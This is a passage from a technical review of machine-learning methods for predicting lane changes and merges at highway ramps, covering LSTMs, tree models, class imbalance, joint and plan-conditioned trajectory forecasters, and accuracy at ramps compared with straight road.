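where tanh squeezes the value into the range from −1 to 1. If a memory value is 0.4, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate 0.8, the new value is 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76. Training sets the weights that determine the gates and candidates, so the network learns which movements are worth remembering.

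Abouras and Elias trained a two-layer LSTM on exiD, the ramp dataset. The input for each vehicle was five frames covering 0.2 seconds. Each frame has six numbers for the vehicle itself (position, velocity and acceleration, each along and across the road) and three for each of eight neighbours (distance, relative speed and relative acceleration), which makes 30 numbers, or 150 over the five frames.

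The last layer gives each manoeuvre a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Scores of 2.0 for left, 0.5 for keep and 0 for right become 74%, 16% and 10%. In training, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the manoeuvre that happened, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. With these scores, the penalty is 0.31 if the car moved left and 2.3 if it moved right.

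Abouras and Elias compared this three-way model with a two-stage one, in which one network decides whether the vehicle will change lanes and, if so, a second decides the direction. They hoped the first stage would give a fast warning. But each of the two networks was as large as the three-way model and took about 1.5 seconds to run, compared with 1.05 seconds for the single model. Accuracy was similar, so they preferred the single model. A two-stage design also can't recover when the first network misses a lane change, because the second never runs. Kılınç and colleagues' filter needed less than 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop, so the delay isn't inherent to the task.

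The design limits what the network can learn about merging. In 0.2 seconds, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves only 10 cm, and a lag driver who has begun to yield has barely slowed. The network's reported 275,843 adjustable weights are exactly the number that two layers of 128 units would have if the first took in all 150 numbers at once. That suggests the five frames enter as one block, in which case the LSTM's memory has little effect.

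The network receives relative speed without a sign, so a gap closing at 5 m/s and one opening at 5 m/s give the same value. Only the change in distance across the five frames, about one metre in this case, distinguishes them.

The vehicle's own position was among the strongest influences on the output for all three manoeuvres. Position is a sensible cue at a ramp, but raw coordinates are specific to one recording, and the same coordinates at another ramp could be a different distance from the end of the lane.

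### Adding hand-built features

Shi and colleagues give their model that distance directly. In their hybrid model, a two-layer LSTM reads the recent track both forwards and backwards and condenses it into a fixed-length summary. The track ends at the moment of the forecast, so reading it backwards doesn't reveal the future. The researchers then combine the summary with features calculated by formula and feed everything to LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees.

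A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time to collision is below three seconds. *Boosting* adds many small trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. A softmax then converts their combined scores into a probability for each manoeuvre. Trees suit hand-built features because they can learn thresholds and combinations, for example that a small gap matters less when the end of the lane is far away.

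For exiD, the hand-built list has 264 features. They include the distance and time headway to the vehicle ahead, time to collision, the distances to the ramp's entry and exit points, and the estimated time to reach them. Three others use the distances *d* to surrounding vehicles:

- **Safe-gap count:** the number of neighbours for which *d* > *μ* + 2*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that distance at the moment of a lane change.
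- **Lane advantage:** the smaller of (*d* to the left leader − *d* to the current leader) and (*d* to the left follower − *d* to the current follower).
- **Closing-gap time:** *d* / (|Δ*v*| + *ε*), where Δ*v* is the relative speed and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Because these formulas are easy to check, their weaknesses at a ramp are easy to see. In highD, the mean distances range from 55 to 84 m and the standard deviations from 48 to 68 m, so a gap must exceed about 150 m to count as safe, but most drivers who change lanes do so with much smaller gaps. Lane advantage suits discretionary changes, but on an acceleration lane with nobody ahead, the measure rates the current lane as better even though the driver has to leave it.

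Closing-gap time ignores whether a gap is growing or shrinking. In the earlier example of a car merging 5 m/s slower than the highway traffic, closing-gap time is 4 seconds for the 20 m lead gap and 5 seconds for the 25 m lag gap. The lead gap therefore appears more urgent, although only the lag gap is closing. The model can partly compensate for such flaws because it also uses the time to collision, the ramp distances and the LSTM summary.

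Shi and colleagues also tried different lengths of track history. For trees without the LSTM summary, one second worked best on highD and six seconds on exiD. The longer history on exiD fits the slow cues at ramps, such as a lag driver easing off, although it may also reflect differences between the sites.

### When lane changes are rare

Drivers keep their lane most of the time. In highD, Shi and colleagues report a ratio of lane-keeping samples to left and right lane changes of up to 252:1:1 with a one-second window and about 81:1:1 with a three-second window. At 81:1:1, a classifier that always predicted "keep" would be right about 98% of the time but would miss every lane change. The ratio in exiD is between 8:1:1 and 2:1:1 because many vehicles there are merging or exiting.

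Researchers handle rare manoeuvres in three main ways. *Resampling* changes the training data by discarding common examples or adding rare ones. SMOTE, a popular way to add them, creates artificial examples by picking points between a real rare example and one of its nearest neighbours of the same class. *Class weights* penalise errors on rare manoeuvres more heavily during training. *Threshold tuning* changes only the final decision, for instance by reporting a merge whenever its predicted probability exceeds 20%.

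On highD, Shi and colleagues used SMOTE and removed ambiguous borderline cases to bring the class ratio to 27:1:1, then applied class weights and tuned thresholds. Macro-F1, a score that counts all three manoeuvres equally, rose by 24 points on average. They skipped these steps for exiD because its classes were balanced enough. Abouras and Elias equalised the classes for both training and testing.

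Resampling distorts the probabilities because the model learns from a false base rate. If resampling changes only the class shares, this formula undoes the distortion:

*p*′ = *p r* / (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *s*),

where *r* is the real share of merges divided by their share in training, and *s* is the same ratio for non-merges. Suppose merges make up half the training data but 10% of real cases. Then *r* is 0.2 and *s* is 1.8, and an output of 60% corresponds to a real probability of only 14%. A planner that took the 60% at face value would brake for many merges that never came.

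In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how much resampling worsened the calibration of two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets, none about driving. The table shows the average calibration error in percentage points.

| Treatment | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 |
| Duplicating rare examples | 6.4 |
| Discarding common examples | 18.6 |
| Class weights | 5.8 |
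| SMOTE, then recalibration on separate data | 2.1 |

Discarding examples did the most harm on the most imbalanced dataset (70 to 1), largely because only about 50 training examples remained. The correction formula did not fix the probabilities produced after SMOTE, probably because artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Class weights did little harm here, although in principle a weight of 81 acts like 81 copies of an example and can inflate the probabilities in the same way.

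Threshold tuning doesn't change the classifier's probabilities. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recommend comparing any new resampling method with threshold tuning. In their benchmark, a tuned threshold balanced the two kinds of error better than SMOTE did. They also found that none of 71 studies of resampling methods reported calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk models, advises against routine resampling when the aim is a reliable probability. A planner also needs a reliable probability to decide whether a 15% chance of a merge justifies braking.

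Balanced test sets cause a related problem. Kılınç and colleagues tested their filter on about 480 samples, split equally among left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping. With complete data, the best version caught about 93% of the changes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the lane-keeping cases. If those rates held in traffic where 2% of moments precede a lane change, the filter would correctly flag about 19 of every 1,000 moments and wrongly flag about 17, so nearly half its alarms would be false. Their calibration results come from the same kind of balanced sample, so they don't show that lane changes forecast at 30% would happen 30% of the time on the road.

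### Neighbours and perceived safety

The models so far treat neighbours as a list of distances and speeds. Two papers from the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also estimate how safe the situation feels to the driver. In *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues combine two views of the traffic. The first is how the vehicle and its neighbours have been moving relative to each other. The second, which they call future interaction, uses time to collision, how long it has stayed below 2.5 seconds (exposure), and how far below, added up over that time (severity). If time to collision was 2.0 seconds for the last half-second, the exposure is 0.5 seconds and the severity is (2.5 − 2.0) × 0.5 = 0.25. A fourth measure describes how unevenly the risk is spread around the vehicle.

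Time to collision assumes that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, so none of these measures forecasts what the neighbours will do. Even so, removing them lowered precision for left changes in highD (the share of predicted changes that were real) from 97% to 87%. On 100 hand-picked safety-critical highD cases, the full model was right 74% of the time, compared with 19% without the risk measures and 10–11% for two earlier models. Guessing at random among three manoeuvres would score 33%, so the selection probably favoured cases that ordinary models get wrong. The size of the gain may not hold for dangerous lane changes in general.

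*KnowLCP*, presented by Lu, Xu and colleagues at the 2026 conference, uses a *Transformer*, a network whose attention layers rebuild each piece of input as a weighted average of all the pieces, with the most relevant weighted most. It adds the risk measures as an extra item in that average at every layer. The model then gave more weight to surrounding vehicles when predicting intent. Removing the risk measures cut precision for left lane changes in highD from 98% to 92%. Supplying all the added driving knowledge as ordinary input, instead of at every layer, gave 95% precision.

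In both papers, a lane-change sample runs from two seconds before the manoeuvre starts to four seconds after. Many of their correct predictions may therefore be of changes already under way, and KnowLCP predicts the intent only for the next time step. Their scores are not comparable with those of a forecast made three seconds before a merge. Neither paper reports results for ramps separately, and perceived safety may work differently there. A model that has learned to associate high risk with staying in lane could miss the forced merges common in congestion.

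A more basic limit of all these classifiers is that they predict one vehicle's manoeuvre at a time. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) notes that most lane-change models use neighbouring vehicles as context but don't predict those vehicles' manoeuvres in the same scene. At a ramp the manoeuvres depend on each other, because the merging driver goes if the lag driver yields, and the lag driver may yield only once the merging car starts to move. Separate probabilities for each vehicle don't show how the two are linked. If the merging car has a 50% chance of going and the lag driver has a 50% chance of yielding, the two actions may nearly always happen together, or one may happen without the other half the time.

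## How do trajectory forecasters handle intent and yielding?

Most current motion forecasters predict several possible paths for a vehicle, called *modes*, and give each a probability, but they don't label the manoeuvre. A merge appears as a path that crosses the lane line, and yielding appears as a path on which the lag vehicle falls back. A planner can compare these paths directly with its own because they give a position for every moment, but it has to infer the intent from them.

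### From manoeuvre labels to queries

Forecasters with several modes need a way to keep them different. A common one, as Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues explain in *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025), is to list the possible modes first and then predict a path for each. The modes can be manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking, which makes the forecaster an extension of the classifiers described above. They can also be goal points on the map. TNT, a model from 2020, scores possible end points and then predicts paths to the highest-scoring ones. An end point in the highway lane then represents a merge, so no one has to label the manoeuvre.

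More recent networks often have no explicit list. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards internal representations such as tokens and queries. A *query* is a set of numbers, learned in training, that the network uses to produce one mode.

Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, use a design of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

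1. The network reads the recent tracks of all vehicles and the nearby map. It encodes positions relative to one another, so it doesn't have to recompute the whole scene each time the ego vehicle moves.
2. Each query collects information from the tracks and the map through attention layers.
3. The network extends each path in stages. After each stage it moves the query's reference point along the path and predicts the next stretch from there.
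4. For each future moment it outputs an expected position and a *covariance*, which describes how uncertain the position is in each direction. A refinement step smooths the path.
5. It gives each mode a probability.

Yadav and Meisen's network forecasts six seconds ahead in half-second steps. It predicts several modes, or possible futures, for the ego vehicle but only a single joint future for the surrounding vehicles, and it steers each of those with a goal position. In training, the goal is the vehicle's true position at some later moment in the recording. On the road, the goal would have to come from another source. For a car on an auxiliary lane, the goal already largely reveals whether the car will merge. Yadav and Meisen built this part to simulate traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, and it would not work for detecting other drivers' intent. QCNet, the earlier network whose attention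 method they reuse, does predict several modes for surrounding vehicles.

### Reading a merge from the modes

Suppose a forecaster predicts six possible trajectories, or modes, for a car on an auxiliary lane, with probabilities of 0.41, 0.27, 0.17, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Only the fourth and fifth cross the lane line, so the probability of a merge is 0.08 + 0.05, or 13%.

To save computing time, a planner might keep only the three most likely modes, which cover 85% of the probability. None of them crosses the line. If the planner rescales them to 48%, 32% and 20%, they look like a complete forecast in which the car is certain to stay in its lane.

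The 13% also depends on the prediction horizon. If the fourth mode crosses the line after 2.5 seconds and the fifth after 4.5 seconds, the probability of a merge within three seconds is 8%.

The probability of a merge also depends on the uncertainty around each path, which is left out if only the central paths are counted. Suppose the third mode ends with the centre of the car 0.5 m short of the line, and the standard deviation of its sideways position is also 0.5 m. Even if that mode is the right one, the centre of the car has a 16% chance of ending up across the line. The mode has a probability of 0.17, so this adds 0.17 × 0.16, or nearly three percentage points, to the probability of a merge.

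### Why training can lose rare modes

Each recorded scene has only one future. If training moved every mode towards that future, all the modes would end up near the average outcome. Where half the cars merge and half stay in lane, the average path runs close to the lane line, and almost no driver would follow that path for long.

To avoid this, many forecasters correct only the mode that came closest to what happened. Yadav and Meisen select it with

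*m*\* = the mode *m* with the smallest Σₜ ‖*Yₜ* − *μₘ,ₜ*‖,

where *Yₜ* is the recorded position at time *t* and *μₘ,ₜ* is the position that mode *m* predicted. The paths of the other modes stay as they were. A separate part of the training raises the probability of the closest mode.

This keeps the modes apart, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will be a merge. Suppose a forecaster has two modes and trains on 100 similar cars. In four seconds, half of the cars travel 100 m and half travel 110 m. Five of the 100 also merge, which moves them one lane width (3.66 m) sideways.

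- If one mode stays in the lane and the other merges, both at 105 m, every car ends up 5 m from the nearest mode.
- If both modes stay in the lane, one at 100 m and the other at 110 m, the error is zero for 95 cars and 3.66 m for the five that merge. The average is 0.18 m.

The second pair is far more accurate but contains no merge. It would still have the smaller error if half the cars merged (1.83 m against 5 m), because differences in speed change a car's position more than a lane change does. Real forecasters have more modes. Yadav and Meisen's training also divides each error by the predicted uncertainty in that direction, so a sideways error usually counts for more than an equal error along the road. Both help, but common variations in speed can still take up the modes that a rare merge would need.

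Other forecasters have no fixed set of modes. SMART, a model from 2024, builds a future step by step, much as a language model builds a sentence, by choosing each small movement from a vocabulary of *tokens*. Each run gives another future. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller version of SMART and limits each choice to the most likely tokens. If the sideways movement that starts a merge is not among them, the merge cannot begin at that step, however many futures the forecaster draws. Even without this limit, a small sample can miss a merge. If a merge has a 13% probability, six independent draws will contain no merge 43% of the time.

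### Separate and joint forecasts

Many forecasters predict each vehicle's possible paths separately. Suppose that in one kind of encounter the merging car goes first 60% of the time and the lag vehicle goes first 40% of the time. Separate forecasts can get both figures right, but a planner that multiplies them as though they were independent will calculate a 24% chance that both vehicles go first and a 24% chance that both yield. Nearly half the probability is then assigned to outcomes that never occur in this example. If the forecast for the lag vehicle puts its chance of going first too high, at say 55% instead of 40%, each vehicle's most likely path has it going first, and the two paths collide.

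A *joint* forecaster predicts the vehicles together, so each of its modes is a whole scene. For example, the merging car may go ahead while the lag vehicle slows in one mode, and merge behind the lag vehicle after it passes in another.

*Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* builds such scenes with game theory. A neural network first reads the vehicles' tracks and the lanes. For each of five modes, it predicts where every vehicle is heading and how much each driver cares about such things as reaching a target speed or avoiding sharp control inputs. An optimiser then adjusts all the vehicles' movements together to minimise a total cost, or *energy*:

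*E* = Σᵢ *E*ᵢ(own) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ(pair)

The first sum covers each driver's own aims, and the second penalises vehicles that get too close to each other. A final step gives each scene a probability.

In a merge, one mode might put a heavy weight on speed for the merging driver and a light one for the lag driver, so the lag vehicle gives way. Another mode might reverse the weights. The optimiser searches for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of paths in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Finding one normally requires solving a linked problem for every driver, but the model solves a single problem by assuming that both drivers in a pair care equally about avoiding each other. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is restrictive. It may often be wrong at a ramp, where one driver usually has priority and the other is running out of lane, although the weights on each driver's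 own aims can partly compensate.

The test used exiD scenes with four vehicles, at least one of which changed lanes. The model used 1.8 seconds of history to predict the next four seconds, and the test site did not appear in the training data. The table compares three versions of each of three neural networks: trained to predict vehicles separately, trained to predict them jointly, and combined with the game. The first figure is the joint error at four seconds for the best of five predicted scenes, and the second is how often vehicles overlapped in the most likely predicted scene.

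| Network | Separate | Joint | Joint with game |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-LSTM | 3.90 m, 3.1% | 2.63 m, 1.0% | 2.37 m, 0.8% |
| VIBES | 2.93 m, 2.1% | 2.47 m, 0.7% | 2.40 m, 0.6% |
| HiVT-M | 2.86 m, 1.3% | 2.57 m, 0.8% | 2.48 m, 0.7% |

Most of the improvement came before the game was added. For V-LSTM, the joint version accounts for 1.27 m of the 1.53 m reduction in error. The joint versions also predict steering and acceleration instead of positions, so joint training may not explain all of that reduction. The goals matter more than they appear to in the table. Removing them from the VIBES version of the game raised its error from 2.40 to 2.64 m, which is worse than the joint network without any game.

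A forecast that every vehicle keeps its current velocity had an error of 2.87 m, smaller than the errors of two of the three separate networks with five attempts each. Its overlap rate was 0.7%, as low as the game's, so a predicted scene without collisions doesn't prove that the forecaster predicted the order of the vehicles correctly.

Hugenholtz and colleagues used urban driving data to check whether forecasts had the right vehicle going first. For 41 pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or joined, they simulated one vehicle accelerating while the other braked, then the reverse, to find which orders were still possible without a collision. AgentFormer, a joint forecaster from 2021 that outputs five scenes, omitted a possible order in 70% of time steps. Many of the omitted orders were probably unlikely, and 89% of the time at least one of the five scenes had the order that actually followed.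 But for two of the 41 pairs, all five scenes had the wrong order even at the last moment when both orders were possible. AgentFormer's most likely scene had the right order 74% of the time, compared with 81% for a constant-velocity forecast.

Joint forecasters also run out of modes when only a few vehicles interact. Three pairs of vehicles, in which either vehicle could go first, can produce up to eight combinations, more than five predicted scenes can cover. Hugenholtz and colleagues built a forecaster to cover the possible orders and gave it the vehicles' true paths, though not their speeds along them. It still missed a possible order in 19% of time steps.

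Yadav and Meisen object instead that joint models assume idealised cooperation, which makes the ego vehicle's predicted path unreliable when another driver doesn't cooperate as expected. They therefore predict the ego vehicle separately from the traffic around it. This keeps a false assumption of cooperation from distorting the ego path, but it doesn't give a planner the probability that the lag driver will cooperate.

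### A forecaster designed for merge zones

*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) tries to make a network focus on merging conflicts. The network represents vehicles as points in a graph and links those that could affect each other because they are close together, one is following the other, or they are in adjacent lanes within 10 m along the road. An LSTM summarises three seconds of each vehicle's motion. Two graph-attention layers then update each summary with a weighted average of its neighbours' summaries.

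Each link carries five numbers: the distance along the road, the distance across it, the relative speed, the time to collision and a code for how the two lanes relate (0 for the same lane, 1 for left, 2 for right and 3 for merging). Laughter adds a bias to each code, initially 1 for merging and 0 for the others, which training can then adjust. This is meant to give merging conflicts priority from the start, but the bias is added to an input rather than to the attention weight itself, so whether it raises or lowers attention depends on the network's other weights. Laughter did not test the network without this bias, so its effect is unknown.

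The network was first trained on unfiltered NGSIM recordings from two US highways. Laughter then adjusted part of it using about 729 vehicles filmed by drone at a merge area in Nanjing, and tested it on a second Nanjing recording of 1,420 vehicles in free-flowing traffic. After the adjustment, the average error on the second recording fell from 4.1 m to 0.865 m over one second, and from 10.8 m to 2.518 m over three seconds.

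Laughter also measured how dangerous the predicted traffic looked. Braking demand in the table is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, normally calculated as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it exceeds 3.4 m/s² when the gap is below 3.7 m.

| Forecast length | Average error | Time to collision below 1.5 s | Braking demand above 3.4 m/s² | "Collision" |
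|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.865 m | 56.7% | 32.4% | 95.0% |
| 3 s | 2.518 m | 74.8% | 57.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 s | 5.034 m | 84.8% | 72.6% | 97.0% |

Laughter counts a collision whenever any two vehicles in a prediction come within 2 m of each other, so the last column cannot be an ordinary crash rate. A scene with 25 vehicles has 300 pairs. If 1% of pairs were wrongly predicted to come that close, independently of one another, about 95% of scenes would count as collisions. The measure also barely responds to accuracy. Adjusting the network cut its one-second error by 79%, but the collision rate fell only from 95.3% to 95.0%.

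The other two safety measures are also hard to interpret. The time-to-collision measure covers any pair of vehicles in which the gap along the road is closing. Its stated definition doesn't require both to be in the same lane, so ordinary overtaking could count as a conflict. Laughter attributes the high rates to the narrow margins of real merging rather than to errors in the model, but doesn't calculate the same measures for the recorded traffic. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the danger was present in the real traffic and how much the forecaster added. Laughter also states that braking demand improved at one second after the adjustment, but the reported rate rose slightly, from 32.0% to 32.4%.

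The network is also poorly suited to predicting intent, because it outputs only one path per vehicle for each forecast length, with an area of uncertainty around it. If a car may merge or stay in its lane, the network can widen that area but cannot predict two separate paths.

### Forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan

All the forecasts described so far leave out what the ego vehicle is about to do. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most existing models do the same, and that this limits their use in planning. A lag driver may hold speed if the ego vehicle waits but slow down if it starts to merge. A planner that ignores this influence may wait for a gap that would open only if the ego vehicle started to move over, which roboticists call the *frozen robot problem*.

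A plan-conditioned forecaster predicts the other vehicles separately for each path the ego vehicle might take. Mustafa and colleagues write the probability of the other vehicles' futures *Y*, given an ego path *X* and the recent history *H*, as

P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) = Πₖ P(*Yₖ* | *X₀*, …, *Xₖ₋₁*, *Y₀*, …, *Yₖ₋₁*, *H*).

At each step, the forecaster predicts every vehicle's next movement from the earlier positions of all vehicles, including the ego vehicle on its planned path. The forecast can therefore show a lag vehicle responding as the merge develops. *INTERACT* adapts SMART in a similar way, without retraining it or changing its design.

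Such a forecaster can overestimate how often other drivers will make room. Suppose 50 of 100 lag drivers are willing to yield. Human merging drivers can often sense this, so they merge ahead of 45 of the willing drivers but only 2 of the unwilling ones, who then have to brake or collide. In the recordings, the lag driver was therefore willing in 45 of the 47 merges ahead, or 96%. A forecaster trained on those recordings learns that the driver behind nearly always yields when a car merges ahead. But if the ego vehicle merged ahead regardless of the signs, only 50% of drivers would be willing. The forecaster can correct part of the error using the lag vehicle's recent speed, but it can't correct for cues that the human drivers noticed and the recordings left out. The energy-based game paper cites earlier research that found the same kind of overconfidence in plan-conditioned forecasts.

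Mustafa and colleagues ran five planners 20 times each in a simulated on-ramp merge, using the same forecaster for all five. Their own planner tries out many ego paths and updates the probabilities of several reactions to each. It had no collisions. Three other planners also used forecasts that depended on the ego vehicle's plan, and they collided in three, four and five runs. The one with four collisions considered only the most likely reaction. The fifth planner, whose forecasts ignored the ego vehicle's plan, collided twice and drove more slowly.

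Mustafa and colleagues attribute the collisions of the three plan-conditioned planners to forecasts that overestimated how cooperative the approaching driver was. The test used simulated drivers who followed a formula, at speeds of about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), so it represents a crawling queue better than a merge at highway speed. With only 20 runs, a planner with a true collision rate of nearly 14% would still have a 5% chance of recording no collisions.

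### Driving models without a separate forecast

An *end-to-end* driving model is a single network trained to turn its inputs into a path or control command. Some of these models contain a prediction stage, but others output no forecast for the surrounding vehicles, so an engineer has no predicted merge to compare with what the other driver did.

Researchers can search for an implicit forecast inside a driving network that doesn't output one. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, did this for two such models, one that imitates recorded drivers and one that learned by trial and error in simulation. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a vehicle's future position from the network's internal values.

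Jeon and colleagues looked at the seconds before collisions. In the imitation model, the signal for the area around the ego vehicle was weak and spread out two to four seconds before the collision, and became strong only in the last second. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, although it crashed too rarely for a firm result. A one-second warning is usually too late, since at 90 km/h the ego vehicle covers 25 m in that time.

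In a further experiment, the researchers altered the models' internal values so that the probe read a different future position for a nearby vehicle. The ego vehicle's plan, which they read with a second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the other. This is evidence that the models use something like a forecast when they choose a path. But in most of these cases, the researchers had introduced a false conflict to see if the plan would avoid it. Only 16 cases for the imitation model and 5 for the other involved correcting a mistaken prediction. Both models also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which suggests that the models partly relied on surrounding traffic for something other than avoiding it.

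These probes could not have detected the intent to merge because they divided the road into squares 12.5 m wide, enough to fit three highway lanes. The two models received lists of vehicles and their positions instead of camera images, so the results may not apply to end-to-end systems that use cameras.

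## How accurate are predictions at ramps, and how early do they come?

Models that predict lane changes make more mistakes near ramps than on straight road, and they are generally less accurate the further ahead they predict. The difference in accuracy between ramps and straight road depends on the model and on how researchers test it.

### Straight road and ramps compared

Abouras and Elias trained the same type of LSTM separately on highD, which covers straight road, and exiD, which covers ramps. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The last two columns are for the two networks in their two-stage model.

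| Seconds ahead | Straight road, three-way | Ramps, three-way | Ramps, change or keep | Ramps, left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 78.1% | 85.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 94.6% | 76.9% | 83.3% | 82.2% |

At one second, the three-way model's error rate at ramps is nearly eight times its rate on straight road (17.2% against 2.2%). At four seconds, the rate at ramps is about four times the rate on straight road.

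Some of that gap may come from the test's design. The network uses only 0.2 seconds of history, which probably hurts it more at ramps, where a lag driver's yielding takes seconds to show. The coordinates may also contribute, because each exiD site has its own x–y grid and some of the roads curve, so speed along the y-axis isn't always sideways speed. Abouras and Elias don't describe converting positions into distances along and across the road.

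Other choices could make both sets of scores too high. Abouras and Elias used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they kept data from the same site or vehicle out of both sets. At 25 frames per second, the last second before a lane change can supply 25 nearly identical samples. If they split the samples at random, the test set contained near copies of the training data. The network also relied heavily on raw position, so it may have memorised where drivers change lanes at each site. This is an inference from the design, and testing the network at unseen sites could check it.

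### Scores at unseen sites

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, keeping whole recording sites out of the training data. Their fusion model resembles the hybrid described earlier, but many of its hand-built features describe trends, such as whether a gap is opening or closing. The table gives macro-F1, the score that counts all three manoeuvres equally, for forecasts 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead.

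| Model | Straight road (highD) | Ramps (exiD) | Difference at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.9, 88.3, 82.6 | 85.3, 71.5, 65.2 | 17.4 points |
| LSTM | 91.6, 88.5, 84.3 | 77.0, 72.3, 68.8 | 15.6 points |
| Trees without trend features | 93.6, 91.3, 87.6 | 90.0, 83.4, 78.2 | 9.4 points |
| Fusion model | 95.1, 92.6, 88.7 | 93.9, 90.7, 85.3 | 3.4 points |

Predictions are therefore less accurate at ramps partly because of the information the model receives. Adding trend features to the tree models raised macro-F1 by less than 1 point on straight road but by 2 to 4.5 points at ramps. The most useful group of features at ramps estimated whether a gap would stay open long enough for the driver to complete the move. Removing that group lowered the fusion model's three-second score by 2.7 points at ramps and 0.7 points on straight road.

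At ramps, a longer history helped an LSTM as well as the tree models. In their earlier paper, Shi and colleagues found that the LSTM did best with two seconds of history on highD but four or five on exiD. This makes it more likely that 0.2 seconds was too short for Abouras and Elias's ramp model.

The comparison between models is less certain than it looks in the table. The LSTM and the trees without trends score within 0.0001 of their results in the earlier paper, even though only the newer paper describes the LSTM as bidirectional. Shi and colleagues probably reused the old results. In the earlier paper, they also seem to have chosen the history length by comparing scores on the test sites, which would make those scores slightly too high. They tested on two highD sites and three exiD sites, so one unusual ramp could shift the result.

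### Errors about direction

Many of the errors at ramps come from confusing left and right lane changes. Abouras and Elias's second network distinguished the two at least 99.5% of the time at every horizon on straight road, but its accuracy fell to 82% at ramps at a four-second horizon.

The scores of Shi and colleagues imply the same pattern. The F1 score for lane keeping is

F1 = 2*K* / (2*K* + *E*),

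where *K* is the number of correct "keep" predictions and *E* is the number of times the model confused keeping with changing. Confusing left with right doesn't affect this score. For the fusion model at ramps, three seconds ahead, the F1 score for keeping works out at 95.2%, and 124 of every 1,000 predictions were wrong. The published scores fit a *K* of about 464 per 1,000, which gives an *E* of about 47. The other 77 errors, or about 60%, must be lane changes predicted in the wrong direction. The same calculation for highD gives fewer than one such error per 1,000 predictions.

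Some of these may be labelling errors, since Shi and colleagues determine the direction at ramps from only 0.1 seconds of sideways speed. A map could also rule some out, because a car on an acceleration lane with no lane to its right can only merge left.

Direction errors matter more for a car in the right-hand through lane, which could exit to the right or move left. If the ego vehicle is one lane farther left and its forecaster predicts an exit, the planner will plan for the car to leave the highway, when the car could instead move into the ego vehicle's lane.

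### Accuracy and base rates

Overall accuracy hides most of these errors when lane changes are rare. Predicting three seconds ahead on highD, the trees in Shi and colleagues' earlier paper were right 99.1% of the time, but their macro-F1 was only 87.6%. A model that always predicted "keep" would be right 97.6% of the time, so the trees made only about three-fifths fewer errors than that model.

Base rates also determine how far a planner can rely on an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lane changes and raises a false alarm in 1% of lane-keeping moments. The table shows the results for 1,000 moments at each dataset's manoeuvre ratio.

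| Keep : left : right | Changes caught | Changes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252:1:1 (highD, 1 s) | 7.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 43% |
| 81:1:1 (highD, 3 s) | 22.9 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 70% |
| 8:1:1 (exiD) | 190 | 10 | 8 | 96% |

On straight road, this detector's main problem is false alarms. At a ramp, nearly all its alarms are correct, but it misses about eight times as many lane changes per 1,000 moments as in the 81:1:1 case because vehicles change lanes much more often at ramps.

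Real detectors are less accurate at ramps. Abouras and Elias' change-or-keep network detected 87% of lane changes two seconds ahead. Its precision on their balanced test set implies a false alarm in about 12% of lane-keeping moments. At 8:1:1, 1,000 moments would include 800 of lane keeping and 200 lane changes. The network would miss 25 of those changes and raise 98 false alarms, so only 64% of its alarms would be correct.

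These ratios also affect macro-F1 scores. The assumed detector's F1 score for lane changes would be 81% at 81:1:1 and 95% at 8:1:1, even though it recognises them equally well in both cases. A model that is equally good on both datasets should therefore score higher on exiD. The fusion model scored 3.4 points lower there, so ramps are harder than that gap suggests.

The 8:1:1 ratio covers all the lanes in view. Nearly every vehicle on an acceleration lane that ends will merge, so the share that merge within the next few seconds can be much higher there. In the left lane, the share can be close to the straight-road figure.

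### How much warning a forecast gives

A score for predicting lane changes "within three seconds" covers both cars that will change lanes in half a second and cars that still look as if they are driving normally, so a high score doesn't mean that the model gives three seconds of warning.

In *Lane-changing intention prediction based on spatiotemporal feature and interaction modeling*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at fixed times ahead, using the NGSIM recordings of two US highways, I-80 and US-101. The table shows their network's accuracy with one or two seconds of history.

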